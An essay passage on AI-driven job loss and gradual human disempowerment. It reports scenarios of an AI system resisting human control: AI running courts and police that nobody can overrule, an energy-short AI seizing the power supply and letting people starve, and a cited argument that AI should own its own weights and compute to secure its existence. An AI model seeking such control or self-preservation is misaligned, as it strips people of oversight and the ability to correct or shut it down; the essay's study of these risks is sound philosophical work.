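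A cheque compensates the translator for her lost income in Goodin's first sense, but it can compensate for other parts of her work only in his second. In "The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)" (2016), the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog named four of these: excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. With enough money and time, she could pursue some of them elsewhere. She could translate poetry for its own sake and become better at it than she was at pump manuals, and find community in a choir.

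Contribution is harder to replace. In *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns ask what justice would require after widespread unemployment, and they treat contribution separately from the other benefits of work. She could still contribute by singing in a choir, but no payment can make her clients need her pages again.

A government can't easily give the translator self-respect by protecting her job, either. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster argued in "Is There (or Should There Be) a Right to Work?" (1988) that people gain self-respect from a job only if it produces something others value, so a job created merely to provide self-respect is likely to defeat its purpose. If the translator knew that her clients kept her on only because a tax made the AI expensive, she might feel more like a recipient of charity than if she had been sent a cheque. Elster's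 point has limits, since farmers take pride in their harvests even where subsidies keep their farms going. People still eat the food those farmers grow, just as the translator's clients would still read her translations.

These losses are a good reason to prefer help that leads to new work, at least for people who want it, and help that costs little but that money can't buy afterwards. A year's notice would let the translator finish the projects she cares about and retrain while she still has an income. A hearing before her employer decides would show that her experience matters, even if she doesn't change the decision. Cash remains better for those who are tired of their jobs, and a scheme that required everybody to retrain would ignore how differently people feel about work.

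### Who should pay

The firms that automate are the most natural candidates to pay compensation, because their decisions put people out of work. In an article for the Social Market Foundation, Parr objects to this by imagining two identical start-ups, one of which grows by hiring staff and the other by buying technology. He argues that it would be odd to tax the second more heavily for harming the people it might have hired, since anyone who could have started a profitable firm and chose not to has also failed to hire them.

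The example is convincing about start-ups, but it leaves out people who already have jobs. A firm that dismisses fifty long-serving employees upsets plans it helped create, while a start-up has only failed to offer strangers an opportunity. We can reasonably ask such an employer for notice and severance pay. An AI firm that wins a freelancer's clients is more like the start-up, because it never employed her or led her to rely on it.

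Parr would raise the money from the profits of all companies, whether or not they automate, and welcomed the British government's plan to increase corporation tax to 25% from 2023. Suppose the translator's clients are companies that keep their savings as profit:

| | Change in yearly tax revenue |
|---|---|
| 25% of the clients' extra profit of 54,000 | +13,500 |
| 25% of the AI firm's profit of 2,000 | +500 |
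| 20% income tax on the 25,000 she no longer earns | −5,000 |
| Total | +9,000 |

Her loss after tax is 20,000, so the extra revenue would cover nearly half of it without any special tax on AI. Almost all of that revenue comes from the clients, who gained most.

If competition forced the clients to pass their savings on to the public, their profits would return to the old level and the 13,500 would disappear. Thousands of households would gain through lower prices instead, and to tax those gains the government would have to tax incomes or spending more broadly. Income tax has the advantage Moser looks for, since it can take more from the rich and less from the neighbour who cleans offices.

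## When humans in general are outcompeted

All the ways of paying the translator depend on a government that is able and willing to collect the money. Governments are able to because most people work and pay taxes, and willing to partly because they need those people's votes and cooperation. If AI systems outcompeted humans at nearly everything, governments might lose both the tax revenue and the motive.

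Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system ever seizing power. People influence these institutions partly on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But much of their influence comes from the fact that the institutions have never been able to run without them, and AI could change that:

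- In the economy, firms have to offer wages that workers will accept and goods that customers want. If AI does the work, most people lose the wages that made them customers, and firms may earn more by supplying each other or a few rich owners.
- In culture, people write the songs, pass on the ideas and live with the results. A belief that ruins its followers tends to run out of followers. If AI systems produce and spread most ideas, harmful ones can last longer.
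- In the state, rulers need taxpayers, clerks, police officers and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that uses AI for these jobs has less to fear from a strike or a mutiny.

Losses in one area also make losses in the others more likely. Owners who grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying and media campaigns that make voters and politicians friendlier to AI, and looser rules then speed up the replacement of workers. Trying to fix a loss in one area can also make another worse. If the state taxes AI to support people who have lost their wages, those people come to depend on the state for their whole income when it needs very little from them.

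Humans could be outcompeted without anyone intending it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a vicious cycle in which people voluntarily give AI systems more and more power, and he doubts that humans would survive long afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues set aside whether today's institutions are just. Their argument is about what could happen, so it leaves open whether anyone would be wronged.

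It is also uncertain whether humans in general will be outcompeted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose control. If progress stalls, or people notice the trend and reverse it, the process could stop after humans have lost many jobs but little power.

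### Richer with a smaller share

Suppose total income today is 100 and humans receive all of it. Some decades later, total income is 2,000 and humans receive 200. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 100% to 10%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford things they need.

A relative loss can turn into an absolute one if some goods are scarce. Suppose humans spend half of their income on land and half on manufactured goods, whose prices stay the same. With an income of 200, they can buy twice as many manufactured goods as before. But nobody can make more land, so the amount they get depends on how much of the other 1,800 in income is spent on land.

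| Part of the other 1,800 spent on land | Humans' share of the land |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 53% |
| 50% | 10% |

In the bottom row, humans have twice as many manufactured goods and a tenth of the land. If the land grows their food, saying that their income has doubled would be misleading.

Political influence is scarce in a similar way. If everyone spends 1% of their income on lobbying and campaigns, humans who once spent 1 unit unopposed now spend 2 against 18. Although a family can enjoy a bigger kitchen whatever the neighbours have, humans may achieve less with twice as much lobbying if the other side does nine times more lobbying than they do.

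The figures don't show who receives the other 1,800. Under present law AI systems own nothing, so all of it would belong to people, directly or through companies and governments. Humanity's total share would then not have fallen, though nearly everyone's individual share would have, and the people left behind would have a familiar complaint about inequality. For humanity's share to fall to a tenth, either AI systems would have to own property or companies would have to keep reinvesting their earnings with no human able to stop them.

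Human work may also keep more of its value than these figures allow for. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that even a very mild preference for things that only people can provide could keep most income going to workers, however capable machines become. The population limits the number of workers but not the number of machines, and people value each extra machine-made good less as such goods become plentiful. Suppose machines make 100 units worth 1 each, while human musicians earn 100. If machine output doubles and the value of a unit falls to 0.4, that output is worth 80. The musicians still earn 100, so their share of income rises from 50% to 56%.

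This is a good reason to doubt that wages must vanish, as long as the people with money want to hear humans play. An AI system that buys things only to pursue its own goals wouldn't care whether a human was playing. High wages also don't guarantee influence, since musicians who play for the owners of an economy may be well paid and still have no say in how the owners run it.

### Whether fair steps can lead to an unfair place

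If the liberty view is right, the clients who stopped hiring the translator wronged nobody, and neither did the people who stopped hiring accountants, drivers and nurses. So it is hard to see how a billion such choices together could wrong anyone.

Nozick's best-known argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* implies that nobody would be wronged if AI outcompeted humans in general. He asked readers to start from whatever distribution of wealth they thought just. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every home-game ticket. Over a season a million people happily pay to see him, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, and people who stayed at home still have everything they had before. Nozick concluded that the new distribution must also be just, because whatever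 arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just. A government could restore the old pattern only by continually interfering with what people choose to do.

The argument works equally well if the fans pay an AI firm. If each payment is just, a world in which humans receive a tenth of all income is as just as one in which they receive all of it. But Nozick's conclusion requires every step to be just. If some firms built their systems by appropriating other people's work, or won customers by fraud, his principle doesn't establish that the result is just.

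The political philosopher G. A. Cohen attacked the claim about people who stay at home in "Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain" (1977). He argued that the value of what people own depends partly on how much others own, and that great wealth can give its owner power over those who never bought a ticket, including children not yet born. In the land table, for example, a farmer who never used AI could still lose the chance to buy a field. Nozick could answer that nobody has a right to buy land at last year's price. That answer is reasonable for the field but weaker for power, because people usually think they have rights about who may rule them.

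In "The Basic Structure as Subject" (1977), Rawls replied to Nozick that an agreement is fair only under certain background conditions, such as roughly equal bargaining power and a fair chance to learn a trade. Many separate agreements can undermine these conditions even if everybody acts honestly. For example, a translator with six possible clients can refuse a bad contract, but thirty years later her daughter may have to accept it because only one buyer is left. Nobody cheated either of them, but the daughter's agreement is less free.

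People cannot work out how each purchase will affect society in thirty years, so Rawls thought that institutions should keep background conditions fair, for example by taxing inheritance, and leave individuals free to get on with their own business. On his view, people who buy AI translations do nothing wrong, but a society that lets the conditions for fair agreements disappear fails its members.

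Nozick's followers object that such taxes take money from people who have done no wrong. Rawls could answer that people are entitled only to what is left after taxes that everybody knew about in advance. Who is right depends on whether property rights exist before the institutions that define them, and philosophers have not settled this. But gradual disempowerment should worry Nozick's followers too, because his theory relies on a state that protects people's holdings, and a state that no longer needs its citizens may stop protecting what they own.

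Another difficulty is that each person contributes so little. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. After all thousand have pressed, the victims are in agony. Parfit argued that each torturer acts wrongly because their acts together cause great harm.

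Unlike torturers, people who use AI gain something worthwhile and belong to the group that suffers the loss. But small losses to many people can still outweigh the gain. Suppose each of a million people can save 100 by replacing a human worker with AI. Each replacement also slightly weakens human influence, a loss worth 0.0002 to each of the million. One replacement therefore saves one person 100 but causes the group a total loss of 200. If everyone does it, each person saves 100, loses 200 and ends up 100 worse off.

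Anyone who refused to use AI would give up 100 and save herself only 0.0002. As with the firms caught in the automation trap, it makes more sense to blame people for opposing a workable rule that would bind everyone than for using AI.

### Losing customers and losing a say

The translator has no right to control how her clients spend their money. A right to vote is different because governments already control her, and voting gives her some control in return. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most countries have joined, citizens have a right to take part in public affairs and to vote in genuine elections, but the treaty includes no right to customers.

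In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master may eat well and do much as he likes, but only as long as his master allows it. If Pettit is right, humans who live comfortably under a power they cannot check are not free, however much their income grows.

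*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as disempowered if they have no practical way to shape important goals, challenge decisions or revise the arrangements that govern AI, even if they are numerous and prosperous. They are permanently disempowered only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence. AI doing work that people used to do is not enough by itself.

Suppose AI does 95% of the work in one country, but voters can remove the government and officials can shut down any AI system. In another country, AI does only 30% of the work, but it runs the courts and the police, and nobody can overrule it. People in the second country have the stronger complaint, even though AI has taken far less of their work.

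It is harder to say how much influence citizens can demand. Someone who keeps her vote while AI-funded campaigns decide every election has lost none of her formal rights. Rawls thought citizens with similar abilities and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing politics whether they are rich or poor, but hardly any existing democracy achieves this. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that citizens acting together must be able to remove the people or systems that rule them.

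Some people think even this worry is exaggerated. An ordinary person already controls almost none of the world's wealth and lives safely under laws that other people wrote. A pensioner may produce nothing that anyone buys and still keep her house and her vote. If the law protects individuals who have little power, perhaps it could protect a whole species in the same position.

The comparison is encouraging, but the people who uphold the pensioner's rights expect to grow old themselves, and politicians need her vote. AI systems that ran the courts would not have these motives. They might uphold human rights reliably because developers trained them to, but everyone's safety would then depend on how well the training worked. Money might not be enough to protect people either. *The blind spot in AI distribution debates* argues that even if a society paid everyone an income from AI, some people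 could remain dependent and subordinate, because the most important AI systems may no longer be for sale like ordinary goods.

People who gave up their power voluntarily may still have a complaint if they can't take it back. In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that people should generally be free to make their own bargains, but he would not let anyone sell himself into slavery, because the seller would give up the very freedom that was the reason for respecting his choice. Voters who let AI assess their taxes can reverse that decision after the next election. If they also gave up the ability to reverse it, their original consent would justify less and less over time, and it would never have justified anything to people who were children when it was given.

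### Acting while governments still need citizens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* that governments must pass laws to tax AI before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens. They propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and bill usage. With a 10% tax, a company would owe the government ten cents for every dollar it bills.

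The tax would go to the country where people use the AI, not the one where the computers are, so countries without AI companies would receive some of the money. It would apply only to final consumers, so if the translator's former clients were businesses that needed pump manuals in English, they would pay no tax on the AI translations that replaced hers.

Irwin and colleagues use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood to show why governments will need new taxes. If α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when governments tax it, the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of the whole economy, is:

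(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε is 1, taxes on work can raise at most 37.5% of national income when workers receive 60% of that income, but only about 9% when they receive 10%. With the lower share, governments would have to find money elsewhere, and people who no longer paid for the state might find it harder to make demands of it.

Irwin and colleagues compare this with countries that depend on oil. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't need them. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state gives citizens free health care and employs many of them. But these citizens cannot vote their rulers out, so the two countries are better examples of people living comfortably with little power. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and its government still answers to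 voters. This supports the argument for acting early, though one country is limited evidence.

The main weakness of the proposal is that a later government could repeal the tax. In "Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?" (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that nineteenth-century elites who feared revolution gave poorer people the vote because a promise of money would not have been believable. The rich could have broken the promise once the danger had passed, whereas people with votes could go on demanding money. A token tax alone is more like the promise than the vote. To last, it would need to come with powers that citizens could still use later, such as control over whether AI systems may run the police.

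The token tax has one advantage over oil revenue. A government can sell oil abroad even if its own people are destitute, but it can collect this tax only if people have money to spend on AI. The advantage disappears if their money comes from the government. A government that pays someone 100 and gets 5 back in token tax would save 95 by not paying her.

### When AI systems are owners

As long as AI is only a tool, the freedom that justifies the translator's loss must belong to the people who make or use it. If AI systems could own property or had claims of their own, losing to one might be more like losing to another person.

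Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want the law to let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. Their reason is the safety of humans, not the welfare of AI. They imagine humans and an AI system with different goals, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
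| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. If the law enforces contracts between them and each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by destroying the other.

The result depends on how much the two sides value later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that sides that value them less will generally just need more trades. But if each side values every trade 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300, and attacking is still better. Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if the reduction is less than 0.06% per trade, which is plausible if the two sides trade thousands of times a year, but not if they trade once a month.

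Humans would also need to have something to sell. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because her half hour is worth $500. In the same way, an AI system short of computer chips might pay humans to look after its machines even if it could do the work better itself, because humans don't run on chips. But humans do use energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

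Their argument therefore doesn't reduce human loss to ordinary competition. They recommend property rights for AI systems because those rights benefit humans, and that reason would lapse if the rights stopped protecting people, as the licence to compete can. They also argue that owning property need not bring political power, since foreign companies own property in many countries where they cannot vote. They would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves freely, and they make no strong recommendation about votes. This approach would help to separate market share from political standing, although rich AI systems might still be able to pay for influence.

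In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a commenter asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. Goldstein and Salib partly answer this in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*. They argue that AI systems would work harder and invent more if they could keep some of their earnings, as free workers do compared with serfs. Even if AI systems used half of all resources, humans would be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been.

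If AI rights raised growth from 3% a year to 5%, and AI systems took half of all income from the start, humans would be poorer than they would have been without AI rights for the first 36 years. If AI systems took nine-tenths, it would be 120 years. Goldstein and Salib would tax wealthy AI systems and redistribute the money, which would shorten this period. But the argument compares only incomes and leaves out who makes the decisions.

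In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that AI systems run "A-corps", companies that could own property, make contracts and be sued, but would each have identifiable human owners. They answer the objection that this would speed up gradual disempowerment by arguing that, without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share the money, and human voters could forbid AI in critical sectors.

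This is a fair challenge to anyone who criticises A-corps without saying what would be better. But Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to lose their resources to better-run ones. By the same process, an A-corp that gave up profits to spare a town's jobs could lose to one that did not, whatever its human owners preferred. Arbel and colleagues' answer also relies on voters keeping real control, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that voters could lose it.

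Other writers disagree about whether AI should own anything. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) warns that AI systems that could build up wealth and use it independently would be a new kind of economic actor, whose interests may not match human welfare. Companies can own property too, but lawmakers created them so that people could pool their resources. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI systems should have inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and of the computing power they need to exist. Few countries guarantee humans anything similar, and it would be strange to guarantee an AI system computing power permanently while a translator it replaced could lose her home.

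The argument that humans would be losing to AI in ordinary competition is most convincing if some AI systems are persons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could be a person in Rawls's political sense without feelings. It would need a sense of justice and a conception of a good life that it could pursue and revise. They don't think any present system qualifies. If a future system did and worked as a translator, Dworkin's argument for allowing bare competition harm would seem to protect it as fully as it protects a human rival.

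But Dworkin's swimmers each occupy one lane, whereas an artificial person might copy itself and occupy all of them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that Rawls's principles were meant for people similar enough in their powers that nobody can dominate the rest. They doubt this would hold for persons who can copy themselves, merge again and live indefinitely, and they ask how many votes such a person should have. They conclude that artificial persons would have real claims, but that the rules of a shared society would have to change. The new rules might well include limits on copying or wealth that would be unnecessary among humans.

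Recognising AI persons would also strengthen the human complaint about having no say in rules made by AI systems. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI, Emma, with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. She has to live under human laws but cannot vote, own property or make contracts, and she may be wronged by having no say. If so, humans who had to live under rules made by AI systems would be wronged for the same reason.

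Some utilitarians see no injustice in a falling human share. They argue that it is arbitrary to care whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, and that a future full of flourishing AI systems could be good even if humans had little power in it. If AI systems can flourish, their interests surely count. But greater total well-being doesn't show that nobody was wronged in the process, any more than the net gain of 31,000 shows that nobody owes the translator anything.

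Many opponents would rather prevent the problem. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that a dozen American states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood. They also quote the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, under which developers should not design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". They reject the bills' approach because a law cannot remove claims that a person really has, but they agree that people should decide whether to create such persons before anyone does.

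### Who could complain

People alive while their influence is disappearing have the clearest complaint. They can direct it at particular people, such as officials who put AI in charge of the police with no way to overrule it, or companies that paid to defeat a law that would have kept humans in control. The complaint is weaker against the millions who merely bought something cheaper, and weaker from someone who voted for each step knowing where it led, though few would have known.

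It is harder to show that future people are wronged. Parfit pointed out that large social changes affect who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore, after a few generations, who exists. A woman born in 2120 into a world that AI systems control would probably never have been born if people had kept control. If her life is worth living, the people who gave up control did not make her worse off.

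A woman born in 2120 might never have existed if people in 2030 had acted differently. This matters if her complaint has to compare her life with another she could have had, but much less if it is about power. A child born into slavery would not have existed if her parents had never been enslaved and brought together, but the people who enslave her still wrong her. Similarly, the woman born in 2120 can object to whoever rules her without her consent. Her complaint against people in 2030 is less direct, but they could have foreseen that she would want a say, and they still made sure she would never get one.

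Thomas Jefferson made a related argument to James Madison in a 1789 letter, writing that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation may bind the next. He calculated that every law should expire after 19 years. Hardly anyone has adopted his timetable, because people need laws that last longer, but it is easier to accept that each generation should be able to change the laws it inherits. People who let AI systems take over irrevocably would deprive all later generations of that ability, even if those generations were very rich.

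It is less clear that humanity as a group could be wronged. A nation can be wronged by conquest, and international law recognises a right of peoples to govern themselves. But humanity has never governed itself as a single body. It has no parliament that could agree or refuse to hand over power, and no one can speak for all of it.

Groups can also suffer losses that wrong nobody. A language may die out because parents choose to raise their children in a more widely spoken one. If nobody forced or shamed them into it, the loss is sad, but their grandchildren have no obvious claim against anyone. A shrinking human share of the world's music, science or income might be a loss of this kind. Self-government is different because each person relies on it to protect everything else she has, including any compensation an earlier parliament promised her.
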